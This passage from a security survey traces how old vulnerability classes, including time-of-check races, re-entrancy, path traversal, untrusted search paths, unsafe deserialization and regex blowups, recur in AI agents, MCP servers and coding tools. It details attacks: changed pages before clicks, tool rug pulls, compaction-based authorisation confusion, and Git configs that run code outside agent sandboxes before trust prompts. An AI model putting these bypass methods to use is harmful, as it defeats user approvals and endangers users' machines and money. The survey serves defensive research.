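They also wrote a tool that searched source code for pairs of calls using the same name. In sendmail, a mail program that attackers had often exploited, the tool reported 24 possible intervals, and they confirmed five by hand. One of the five let an attacker make a secret file readable to everyone. The next version of sendmail fixed this by changing permissions through a file descriptor, on systems that had a call for doing so.

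### From links to containers and contracts

Two American research projects of the 1970s, Protection Analysis and RISOS, had already described the class as a kind of timing flaw. In the 1990s it appeared mostly as the symbolic-link race, in which the attacker swaps in a file-system shortcut. The mail program binmail checked that a mailbox was an ordinary file and then added the letter as root. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the mailbox with a link to the password file. An attack on the passwd program redirected one link three times in a single run, leaving a file in the victim's directory that let the attacker log in as the victim without a password.

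Containers, which give a program its own restricted view of a machine's files, brought the same fault to cloud computing. EPFL, a Swiss university, lists a race in the container software Docker that still gave root access to the host's files in 2019. Docker's copy command worked out where a path led inside the container, then used the result as root. Between those steps, a program in the container could replace part of the path with a link.

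The theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, shows that the class needs neither files nor two programs running at once. In simplified form, a withdrawal from such a contract looked like this:

```
amount = balance[msg.sender];
msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
balance[msg.sender] = 0;
```

The DAO, a contract on Ethereum, read the caller's balance, sent the money, and then set the balance to zero. On Ethereum, sending money to a contract also runs that contract's code. In June 2016 an attacker used a contract that requested another withdrawal each time it was paid. The DAO had not yet set the balance to zero, so it paid again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly 50 million dollars, and the Ethereum community reversed the theft only by changing the blockchain's history for that money.

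This variant is called re-entrancy because the outside contract re-enters the function before the first call has finished. The usual fix is to set the balance to zero before sending the money. A contract can also set a lock that rejects new calls until the current one ends.

| Case | What the program checked | What it then did | What was different by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| xterm | The user may write to the file | Opened the same name as root | The name led to another file |
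| binmail | The mailbox is an ordinary file | Added a letter as root | The mailbox was a link to the password file |
| Docker | The path stays inside the container | Copied files as root | Part of the path was a link to the host |
| The DAO | The caller has a balance | Sent the money again | The money had gone, but the recorded balance was the same |

### Why agents have the same cause

An agent's model decides what to do using a copy of the state in its prompt, and that copy doesn't change when the original does. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between the screenshot and the click for an agent that controls a computer through screenshots. With Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks, the delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds, whereas file races often gave the attacker only milliseconds.

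Approvals lengthen the gap between a check and the action that relies on it, because a person may take minutes to respond and some hosts store the answer indefinitely. Many parties can also change the state. Colleagues edit the same documents, strangers send email, prices on websites change, and other agents work on the same project.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first study of these races in language-model agents. They started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed the injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, they found that the correct sequence of calls included an early call that read something a later call assumed had stayed the same. The figure is a count of opportunities for a race, since the tests had no attacker, and an unexpected change would do little harm in many of these tasks.

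They tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tool descriptions. It found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own call sequences and 14% in the agent's plans, where it did only slightly better than chance at telling vulnerable plans from safe ones.
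- Combining two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

With all three together, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may cover only the plans the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66.

Combining calls is the most promising of these defences, but it saves time by running the second call before the model can read the first result. This works for a pair such as "look up the channel, then post to it", but not when the model has to read a document to choose the next action.

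### Pages that change before the click

Research on the subject is still thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, places only two papers in its category for such races, *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers.

The tests used nine artificial pages and five real websites. On some pages, an advertisement or pop-up moved over the button the agent was about to click. On others, a price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it, exceeding the user's $600 limit. A third group contained login codes and puzzles that expired while the model was working.

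All ten agents failed on the changing prices and the expiring steps. Three resisted the moving buttons because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code, while the other seven clicked a screen position. Selecting by identity works much like using a file descriptor. It keeps the agent on the right button but doesn't reveal that the button now buys something more expensive.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor that records changes to the page while the model works and cancels the action if it finds any. Without the monitor, one of the agents failed in all 14 cases, and a warning in the prompt made no difference. With it, the agent failed in none of them over ten runs each. An attacker would find it hard to change the page in the remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click.

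The test counted a cancelled action as a success for the defence, so it doesn't measure how many tasks the agent could still finish. The researchers acknowledge that many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, which would cause unnecessary interruptions. The monitor also checks only the page, so it would miss an item that sold out on the shop's server before the page updated.

Xu attacked desktop agents from another program on the same machine. In one test, a hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button a second after the screenshot, and Claude Opus 4.6 clicked on the attacker's window in all 45 trials. A check that compared the screen with the earlier screenshot just before the click caught every attack of this kind. It caught almost none of the attacks that put an invisible layer over a web page, because the two screenshots were identical. All these attacks assume that a hostile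 program already runs under the user's account, which is a strong assumption because such a program can often do harm without the agent's help.

### Approvals that outlive what they approved

Ordinary races have also recurred in the software around the model. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on a user's computers after asking for approval. In February and March 2026 its developers had to repair the link between approval and command four times:

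- The program checked the working directory at approval but looked it up again when it ran the command, so an attacker could redirect a link in between (VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.25* describes the flaw).
- An attacker could do the same with a directory further up the path, as in VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.26*.
- The approval covered a command name such as "tr" but not the program that the name led to, according to GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026).
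- The approval covered the name of a script, whose contents could then change. GitLab records a first repair on 7 March that missed two kinds of script, and a complete one two days later that compares the file with a snapshot from the time of approval.

All four are literal recurrences. The flaw in the parent directory is the one Bishop and Dilger's formula covers. The developers fixed that flaw one version after they fixed the one in the directory itself.

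The code editor Cursor had a slower version of the problem. A project's configuration file can name a tool server and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve this configuration only once, so anyone who could edit the shared project could later replace the command without triggering a new request. Check Point Research reported the flaw to Cursor in July 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) labels it as command injection, so the small number of races in agent records partly reflects how people label such flaws.

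Some approval flaws look like races, but nothing changes between the approval and the action. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes coding assistants from six companies that followed a symbolic link out of the project folder. The attacker plants the link in advance, so the flaw is that the assistant doesn't work out where the file name leads.

Tools can change after a user has approved them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term "rug pull" for a server that gains trust and then alters its tool descriptions, code or address. The protocol makes this easy. Users in effect consent to a tool's name, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out, and the server can keep the name while replacing the definition. This is the same problem as with file names, but the interval between approval and use may last for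 months.

MCP servers often change while keeping the same identifier, even when no one intends harm. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that 40.6% of those with several versions had changed their meaning or destination in this way. About 4% had moved to a different host. The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so it can't show when those change.

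Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined what such updates allow a tool to do. In one release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands, the main tool gained an argument for choosing the command interpreter. Every old request still worked, so the update counted as compatible. But a user who had limited the permitted commands with one interpreter in mind could no longer be sure what those commands would do.

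The researchers compared successive versions of 39 servers and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's permitted inputs had changed. In 580 of these, all old requests still worked, but 412 of the 580 also allowed new inputs. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. These came from a small number of servers, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. The researchers also checked eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that requests approval again after such a change, although they couldn't determine how two of them behave.

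A client that asked for approval again after every change to a tool's inputs or description would have made 2,004 requests over the versions in the study. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the new version accepts an input that the old one did not, which would have required 645 requests. But under their rule, a change to the description alone triggers no request, and a malicious server can put instructions for the model there. Neither rule detects a server that keeps the tool's definition and changes the code behind it.

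### Several agents at work on the same files

Agents can also invalidate each other's checks. *Position* (2026) argues that designers of multi-agent systems should prioritize concurrency control, and gives an example with two coding agents. Agent A reads a shared module and starts writing code that depends on it. Agent B rewrites the module before A finishes, so A's code fits a version that no longer exists, which is called a stale read. If both agents had edited the module, the later save might have erased the earlier one, which is called a lost update.

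These are reliability failures as long as every agent is trustworthy, because Bishop and Dilger's second condition requires an untrusted party who can change the state. An attacker could meet that condition by getting one agent to change a file at the right moment. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the common toolkits LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rules about which agent may write to shared data, and they detect conflicts only afterwards, if at all.

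Databases have two standard remedies for races. With locks, a program reserves the data it needs while others wait. With optimistic control, programs don't wait, but each checks before saving whether anything it read has changed. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that both suit agents badly. A lock held while a model reasons can block other agents for minutes. Optimistic control can make an agent discard minutes of work because another agent added a line to a log that the first had only skimmed. *CoAgent* proposes letting the model judge which changes it can ignore. This saves work, but it would be a weak security check if an attacker had written the change.

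### When an agent's context is shortened

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the host has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues investigated in November 2026 whether a user's authorisations survive compaction (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*).

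Progent, one of the defences tested, derives its rules for tool calls from the user's latest message. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex placed the summary in a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions. After a compaction, a defence that reads the latest user message therefore reads model-written text, which may include details from an attacker's document.

In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice from an attacker said. The notice contained a different account number, stated as fact, and no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a newer model wrote the rules, the rate was 59%. Rules derived from the user's own words never allowed the payment. When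 an agent acted on the summary and the rules derived from it, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Strong models usually recognised hidden instructions and marked them as suspicious in the summary. They rarely marked a false account number, because it looked like any other account number. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any defence that sees text without knowing who wrote it. If it accepts a value from a genuine document with probability p(genuine) and from a forged one with probability p(forged), then

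p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

D measures how different genuine and forged notices are, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If D = 0.1, a defence that accepts 90% of genuine notices must also accept at least 80% of forged ones.

However, Progent normally writes its rules once, at the start of a session, so a later summary can't affect them. The researchers made it write new rules for each request because the agent completed only 12% of second tasks with fixed rules and 68% with new ones.

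The researchers describe this failure as one of attribution, and as a form of confused deputy, because the record of who said what is lost. It resembles a race in that the user authorises something, the context changes, and the agent acts later. But a fresh check just before the action, which would fix a race, would read the same summary here and give the same wrong answer. The attacker also doesn't need to act between the authorisation and the action.

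In their remedy, the host authenticates each user message when it arrives and gives the exact words to the defence, while the agent keeps working from the summary. In 40 AgentDojo runs with attacks, seven attacks succeeded when Progent read the summary, and none did with this remedy. OpenAI made a related change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewing model now attributes summaries to the assistant.

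### Which remedies carry over

Binding an approval to exact content carries over best to AI agents. European payment rules already require the code a customer enters to be tied to the amount and payee on the screen, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a similar system for agents. A separate gateway stores the complete tool call, displays it to the user, has the user's phone sign a digest of it (a short value computed from the content), and runs only the stored call.

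In scripted tests this stopped every attempt to substitute another action or reuse an approval, while approvals that named only a session or a run stopped none. In four of the eight agent toolkits that the researchers could assess, something could still change the action after approval. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when they saw the gateway's display and 30% when they saw the agent's own description of its action. The study had no human participants, and flooding a simulated approver with requests still succeeded about half the time.

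*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a simpler check for payments made through web pages. The software records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and cancels the payment if they differ, no matter when or how the page changed them.

Exact binding guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, but it can't guarantee that the action still makes sense. Suppose an agent finds an invoice in a mailbox and the user approves the payment, but the supplier then writes that the invoice was a mistake. If the agent pays, the payment is wrong even though the amount and recipient are exactly what the user approved.

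In a database, a lock would stop the data from changing between the agent's check and its action, but locking a mailbox would mean refusing new mail, and a shop won't freeze its prices while a customer's agent decides whether to buy. Transactions, which undo all their steps if one fails, can restore a file or a database entry, but they can't take back an email that somebody has read. The agent can read the mailbox again just before it pays, which shortens the time between check and payment but doesn't eliminate it.

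Version checks work on outside systems that support them. HTTP lets a program ask a server to change a document only if the document hasn't changed since the program read it. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar check for browsers, which would carry out a click only if the relevant part of the page hadn't changed. This would close the remaining 0.13-second gap on the page, but the browser still wouldn't detect a change on the shop's server.

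The condition therefore has to reach whoever controls the state. Stock exchanges have long accepted limit orders, such as an order to buy only at or below a given price. The exchange checks the price and makes the trade in one step, so it doesn't matter how long ago the buyer looked at the price. An agent that can send "buy at no more than $600" to a shop has the same protection, but most checkout pages have no field for a maximum price.

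## File, data-loading and memory flaws, and classes that faded

Many old flaws reach agents through the ordinary code around the model, which opens files, starts programs and loads data. Attackers usually don't need to mislead the model, and some of these attacks succeed before the host has contacted it. Other classes that were once common in vulnerability records have faded, so not every old class returns on every new platform.

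### Paths that leave the permitted folder

Path traversal was the second most common class from 2000 to 2002, accounting for 7.0% of 3,480 records in early figures from CVE (2002). Web servers often tried to prevent it by rejecting any address that contained "../". In 2000, researchers got past such a check in Microsoft's web server by writing the slash in an unusual encoding. The server checked for "../" before it had finished decoding the address, so the path it opened was different from the one it had checked.

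The fix for mcp-server-git (CVE-2025-68145) checks where a path leads instead of searching it for dangerous characters. According to GitHub's advisory, the server now follows any links in the permitted repository's path and the requested path, then confirms that the requested path is inside the repository before running any Git operation. Such a check has to compare whole folder names, because "project-old" starts with the same letters as "project" but lies outside it. A race is still possible if a link changes after the check.

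### Repository settings that run commands

Git reads settings from several files, including one inside each repository, and the repository's settings override the user's. The core.fsmonitor setting names a program that Git runs to find changed files quickly during routine operations, such as checking a project's status. Checking the status of a stranger's repository may therefore run the stranger's program. An ordinary clone doesn't copy the settings file, so the attacker has to deliver the repository some other way, such as in an archive or on a shared drive.

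In 2021 researchers at Sonar, a security company, found that code editors ran Git in this way before asking users whether they trusted a folder. Microsoft and JetBrains changed their editors to wait for the answer. GitHub left its editor Atom unchanged because it considered the attack outside the threats Atom was meant to resist. Many terminal programs also ran Git automatically to display a project's status, so entering the folder was enough to start the attacker's program.

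Five years later, the security company Manifold disclosed eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents. The agents ran Git in the background to check the current branch and which files had changed. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the attacker's program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval request. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user had logged in. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) labels the flaw in the agent goose as code injection and reports that the program ran before any contact with a model.

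Anthropic had to repair its coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly. Version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, no longer checked a project's Git status before the user accepted the trust prompt. But Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands at that stage. Nizry tried two other kinds of setting that can make Git run a program, without success. A third worked, because a repository's settings can specify the program Git uses to verify signatures. Claude Code's own project settings could also run commands before the prompt.

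Anthropic fixed these problems by mid-December. Manifold then found the original startup behaviour again in version 2.1.193, from June 2026. Anthropic fixed it within three version numbers, but a second attack route, through one of Claude Code's review commands, still worked on 1 September. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were also still vulnerable on that date. The Hacker News lists fixed versions of OpenAI's Codex, but Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes the attack on Codex as still possible.

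These flaws were evidently not hard to find. Five of Manifold's eight reports were marked as duplicates (paddo, 2026, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*), and OpenAI credited three unrelated groups for the flaws in Codex. A reader of Sonar's account of the editors could have predicted the same problem in coding agents, because they also open strangers' projects and run Git in them.

One possible fix is to blank the dangerous setting every time an agent runs Git. grith, a company that sells security software for coding agents, tested this on Git 2.43.0. Blanking core.fsmonitor stopped the attack, but a protection Git's developers added in 2022 did not. However, Nizry's second attack used different settings, and Sonar's researchers thought it would be very hard to compile a list of safe ones. Git's maintainers had told them that Git would always have features that were dangerous in an untrusted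 folder.

The safer fix is to run no Git commands until the user decides to trust the folder. Security then depends heavily on that decision, and Sonar warned that frequent trust prompts can tire people into accepting them. Trusting a project may also allow more than the user expects. Datadog Security Labs showed that Codex can start a local tool server named in a project's settings as soon as the project opens, without any call from the model.

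### From search paths to tool names

Name confusion occurs when a program looks something up by a short name and an attacker can control what it finds. Some Unix users included the current directory in their search path, the list of places where the shell looks for programs. An attacker could name a program "ls", after the command that lists files, put it in a shared directory, and wait for an administrator to type "ls" there. Administrators learned to leave the current directory out of the search path, or to type a program's full location.

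Cursor had this flaw on Windows. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes how the security company's researchers renamed the Windows calculator "git.exe" and put it in a repository. Cursor opened the calculator when it loaded the project, and then kept opening it. The CVE record, CVE (2026), labels the flaw as an untrusted search path. Unlike the attack through Git's settings, this one works with an ordinary clone, because git.exe is one of the project's files.

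Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that Cursor probably asked Windows to run "git" without giving its full path, so Windows searched the project folder for it. If so, specifying the full path would solve the problem. Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and published it the following July, when The Hacker News found no patch. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor later said it had dealt with the flaw the day before publication. The site also describes similar behaviour in another editor, Trae.

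Package managers, which download other people's code by name, extended the problem to the internet. An attacker can register a misspelling of a popular package and wait for somebody to mistype the name. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan published packages with the same names as companies' internal ones. Some companies' systems installed the public versions instead of their own, which ran Birsan's code inside more than 35 organisations. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names too.

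A lock file records the exact version and a digest of each package, so a later download can't silently substitute another. But it doesn't help if the developer or the model chose the wrong package name.

Two of an agent's tool servers may both offer a tool called "send_email". If the host stores tools by name alone, one may replace the other, and a message could go to the wrong server. This is a literal recurrence, and the host can prevent it by storing each tool under both its name and its server's identity.

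Because the model chooses tools partly by their descriptions, a hostile server can also write a description that attracts requests meant for another server's tool. The model may choose the wrong tool even if the two have distinct full names. A script that always called the same server's tool would not have this problem. Developers can limit the damage by connecting an agent only to the servers it needs for a task.

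### Data that can run code

Programs often serialize an object, turning it into a sequence of bytes that they can save or send. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes, and some formats can include instructions for doing so. A program that loads a stranger's file may therefore run the stranger's code. In 2015, researchers showed that many Java business applications had this flaw. Attackers could run a command on a server by sending an object that combined pieces of code already there.

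Python has a similar format called pickle, which developers have widely used to store a model's learned values. vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, loaded pickle files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face without restricting what they could do. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) describes how a malicious model file could therefore run code on the server. To fix this, vLLM's developers switched on a restricted loading mode in PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses. GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) explains that the fix failed on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 because the restricted mode had its own flaw.

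vLLM also used pickle for messages that it received over a network. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10. For the person running the server, refusing unfamiliar models would not have helped, because the attacker only needed to reach the network connection.

A third flaw in vLLM, disclosed in November 2025, worked even with the restricted mode on. vLLM accepted prompts as arrays of numbers, known as tensors, as well as text. A sparse tensor saves space by listing only the values that are not zero and their positions. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) describes an attack with these steps:

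1. A user of the server sends a sparse tensor with a position outside the array's bounds.
2. vLLM loads the tensor in restricted mode. This mode limits the kinds of object in the data, but PyTorch doesn't check the positions by default.
3. vLLM converts the tensor to an ordinary array, and PyTorch writes a value outside the memory set aside for it.
4. The server crashes, or the attacker may be able to run code on it.

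The advisory labels this flaw as both unsafe deserialization and an out-of-bounds write, so it could count towards either class. The first fix, in version 0.11.1, only turned the feature off by default. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), anyone who turned it back on was still exposed to crashes until version 0.13.0 added the missing check. A more general fix for deserialization flaws is to use a format that can hold only data, but the program still has to check that the data is valid.

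### Patterns that take too long to match

Programs often use regular expressions, which describe text patterns, to check or split input. Many matching engines try one way of fitting the text to the pattern, then go back and try another if it fails. A badly designed pattern can make the number of attempts enormous. In July 2016 the programmers' site Stack Overflow went down for 34 minutes because one post contained about 20,000 consecutive spaces, and matching a pattern against them took roughly 200 million checks.

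The official TypeScript kit for MCP had this kind of flaw (CVE-2026-0621) in the code that reads resource addresses. Part of an address could be a list of items separated by commas. Miggo, a security company, gives the pattern before and after the repair:

```
before:  ([^/]+(?:,[^/]+)*)
after:   ([^/,]+(?:,[^/,]+)*)
```

In the first version, [^/]+ matches any run of characters other than a slash, including commas, so the engine can treat each comma as a separator or as part of an item. Text with k commas and one letter between each pair can be divided in 2ᵏ ways. If the whole address fails to match, the engine may try all of them, about a million for 20 commas and a billion for 30. The repaired pattern doesn't allow commas inside items, so the same text can be divided in only one way.

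A single request could fully occupy the processor and make the server unavailable. The flaw affected servers that used this type of address and accepted requests from untrusted clients, according to GCVE's *GHSA-8R9Q-7V3J-JR4G* (2026). Version 1.25.2 fixes the flaw, and the advisory also recommends time limits on requests. VulnCheck rated its severity 8.7, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-0621 Detail*.

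Developers who write servers in Go or Rust largely avoid this flaw if they use the language's usual regular-expression library. Both libraries keep matching time roughly proportional to the length of the text, and as a result they lack some convenient features. These libraries don't protect against the structural form of resource exhaustion, in which hostile text keeps a model reasoning or calling tools. Preventing that requires a limit on the time, money or number of calls an agent can use for a task.

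### Memory errors beneath the agent

Most agent frameworks are written in Python or TypeScript. Both languages manage memory automatically and check positions in ordinary lists and arrays, so an out-of-range position may cause an error or return no value, but it doesn't overwrite adjacent memory. C and C++ programs normally make no such check unless the developer adds one. Developers of agent frameworks therefore avoid most memory errors through their choice of language.

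The protection ends where a Python program calls code in another language. vLLM's tensor-loading code is in Python, but the out-of-bounds write happened in PyTorch's C++ code. Inference engines, the programs that run models, rely on such code for speed. Agents that use the web also depend on browsers written largely in C++. In 2020, Google's Chromium project reported that about 70% of its serious security bugs were memory errors. Agent developers can't fix those bugs, but they can update the browser quickly and run it in a sandbox with few permissions.

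For memory errors, the programming language matters more than the application's purpose. The fall in Android's memory errors as its developers adopted safer languages also fits this pattern. A safer language does little against the other classes. The affected code in goose was written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but Git still ran the attacker's command because the repository's settings specified it.

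### Format strings, PHP inclusion and device names

In C, a developer who writes `printf(text)` instead of `printf("%s", text)` lets the text act as a format string. An outsider who controls that text can include a formatting code that can make the program write to memory. An outsider who controls a Python format string can sometimes read internal values, but Python has no formatting code that writes to memory.

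In the mid-2000s, format-string flaws did not seem likely to disappear. Dark Reading's *Hot New OS Flaw* described them as "becoming popular". MITRE noted that they were more common in reports about open-source software, partly because researchers could find the vulnerable function calls with crude searches. Being easy to find probably also helped to eliminate these flaws, since compilers can search for the same calls and warn developers.

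PHP remote file inclusion had seemed a much greater threat after it jumped to 913 records in 2006. A typical vulnerable page loaded a code file whose name came from a variable. An old PHP feature called register_globals let visitors set some variables through the page's address. PHP could also load code directly from another website, so an attacker only had to put the address of a hostile file in a link.

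Christey told Dark Reading in *Beware of the Quiet Ones* that many web hosts left register_globals on, which exposed their customers. But PHP 5.2, released in November 2006, stopped loading code from other websites by default, and PHP's developers later removed register_globals. Most later platforms never combined these two features, so projecting the 2006 figures onto mobile apps or smart contracts would have predicted a flaw that was almost impossible there.

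The flaw with MS-DOS device names was narrower still. Windows reserves names such as CON and NUL for devices in every folder, a rule inherited from MS-DOS. A program that tried to open one of these names as an ordinary file could reach the device instead and stop responding. Christey and Martin counted 15 records of this class in 2001 and 2 in 2006. Agents that open files on Windows can still encounter these names, but developers whose software runs only on Linux can ignore them.

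### Integer overflow in smart contracts

Integer overflow also depends on the language, but it came back when a new language repeated an old design choice. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, commonly stores whole numbers in 256 bits. Before 2020, a result of 2²⁵⁶ or more wrapped round and started again from zero. In April 2018 an attacker exploited this in the contract for a token called BeautyChain, which let users send the same amount to several recipients:

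total = number of recipients × amount for each = 2 × 2²⁵⁵ = 2²⁵⁶, which becomes 0

The contract checked that the sender had at least 0 tokens, then gave each recipient 2²⁵⁵ of them. Developers could prevent this with a library that checked every calculation, but they had to remember to use it. Solidity 0.8.0, released in December 2020, checks automatically and cancels the transaction if a result is too large. Developers can still turn the check off for part of a program.

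Python's whole numbers grow as needed, so ordinary Python code in an agent framework doesn't have this flaw. JavaScript's standard number type loses precision at very large values, which can cause other errors, but it doesn't wrap round to zero. Wrapping can still occur in the C++ code beneath either language.

### Why some classes travel

The table compares what each class depends on and which change would prevent it.

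| Class | What it depends on | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | File names from outsiders | A check in each program |
| Name confusion | Short names that several parties can claim | Full names, in each program or registry |
| Repository settings that run commands | Tools that obey settings in the folders they open | A trust check in each tool |
| Unsafe deserialization | Data formats that can contain code | A safer format or default loader |
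| Costly pattern matching | Engines that try many alternatives | A different engine or a better pattern |
| Memory errors | Languages that don't check memory access | A memory-safe language |
| Integer overflow | Fixed-size numbers without a check | A default check in the language |
| Format strings | C functions that can write to memory | Compiler warnings and safer functions |
| PHP remote file inclusion | Features specific to PHP | New defaults in PHP |
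| MS-DOS device names | Names that Windows reserves | A check in programs for Windows |

Vulnerability classes seem to spread to new platforms most easily when they depend on something nearly every platform needs and each developer has to prevent them separately. Every new kind of software uses file names and looks things up by short names, so developers have many chances to repeat old mistakes. PHP file inclusion, by contrast, depended on features that few other languages shared, and PHP's maintainers could block most attacks by changing a default setting.

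The maintainers of a shared component may be unwilling to repair it. Git's maintainers could in principle have stopped Git from running programs named in a repository's settings, but some users depend on such features. The maintainers left the problem to the developers of editors and other tools, so Microsoft's 2021 repair did not protect the coding agents that appeared later. When an old vulnerability class depends on a shared component, it is worth checking whether the maintainers changed the component or only advised other developers to be careful.

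Forecasters also need to consider a new language's defaults, as integer overflow shows. Someone who treated overflow as a problem only in C would have missed its return in Solidity. The distinction between general and language-specific classes is easier to draw now that the outcomes are known, and we can't tell from a handful of examples how often it would have worked in advance.

Deserialization may offer a fairer test. PyTorch made its restricted loading mode the default in version 2.6.0, much as PHP changed its defaults, so attacks that hide code in model files should become less common as users upgrade. Flaws like the one in vLLM's tensor loading should persist longer, because each program still has to check the data it accepts.

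## What the records of agent vulnerabilities show so far

Several research teams have counted vulnerabilities in agent software. These counts are a natural starting point for forecasting literal recurrence, but they differ widely on which classes are common. Much of the difference comes from how each team collected its cases.

### Advisories that mention language models

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. After reading each package's documentation, the researchers judged that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models and 16 were supporting software, such as databases. The other 33 had no real connection with language models and accounted for 35 of the advisories, about one in eight.

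The 295 advisories carried 99 different CWE labels. Code injection was the most common, with 24 advisories, followed by unsafe deserialization and general command injection with 22 each. Operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting had 19 each, and path traversal had 18. Inefficient pattern matching, two other resource-exhaustion labels, and SQL injection completed the top ten. The two command-injection labels overlap in meaning. If no advisory carried both, command injection would rank first with 41.

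The researchers also drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 with at least a possible connection to language models, and labelled them by hand using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Two people labelled every advisory separately, then resolved their disagreements. Of the 100 advisories, 37 received several labels.

| OWASP risk | Meaning | Advisories |
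|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Danger from other people's models, data, tools or packages | 44 |
| Excessive agency | A model has more freedom or permissions than is safe | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input makes a model behave in ways its operator did not intend | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Unlimited use exhausts resources or money | 17 |
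| Improper output handling | Software uses a model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Somebody tampers with training or reference data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that applications use to look up text | 1 |

The supply-chain figure is high partly because GitHub's database covers packages that other developers install, so almost any flaw it lists can count as a supply-chain risk.

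The labels for prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling are more informative because they suggest that the model plays some part in the attack. They often occurred together. Of the 29 advisories with at least one of these labels, seven had all three. In one case, an attacker's text in a prompt influenced a tool's arguments, and the system passed them on to be executed without checking.

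That 29% is far higher than the share in Ma and colleagues' records, where 41 of 2,888 flaws (1.4%) needed a model. Their search covered every record for the projects they chose, whereas Shifat and colleagues kept only advisories whose text mentioned language models. The definitions also differ, because Ma and colleagues required the attack to go through a model, while an OWASP label can describe a risk that the flaw contributes to. Anyone forecasting the share of agent flaws that involve the model would have to state which definition and records they use.

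### Two counts of MCP flaws

He et al. searched the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026. Removing duplicates and withdrawn or empty entries left 108. Of these, 72 were irrelevant because "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and other fields. Eight more mentioned the protocol only in passing and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

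Seven of the 24 flaws were command injection, five were path traversal and four were remote code execution. There were two cases each of DNS rebinding and unauthorised access, and one each of four other types. In 18 cases, the software passed outside input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. The study rates 21 of the flaws as critical or high, including the path-traversal flaw in mcp-server-git that GitHub scored as medium.

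The dates are too imprecise to show a trend. For 20 of the 24 records, the researchers had only the year of disclosure, which their software entered as 1 January of that year. They acknowledge that this explains the 14 records in January 2025, but describe the seven in January 2026 as a real burst. At least six of those seven must also have had only a year, because only four records have exact dates and three of those are in September and December 2025.

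The list of 24 also omits the flaws in mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) and the MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596), although the paper mentions both and reports that its filtering retained all known high-severity MCP cases from public advisories.

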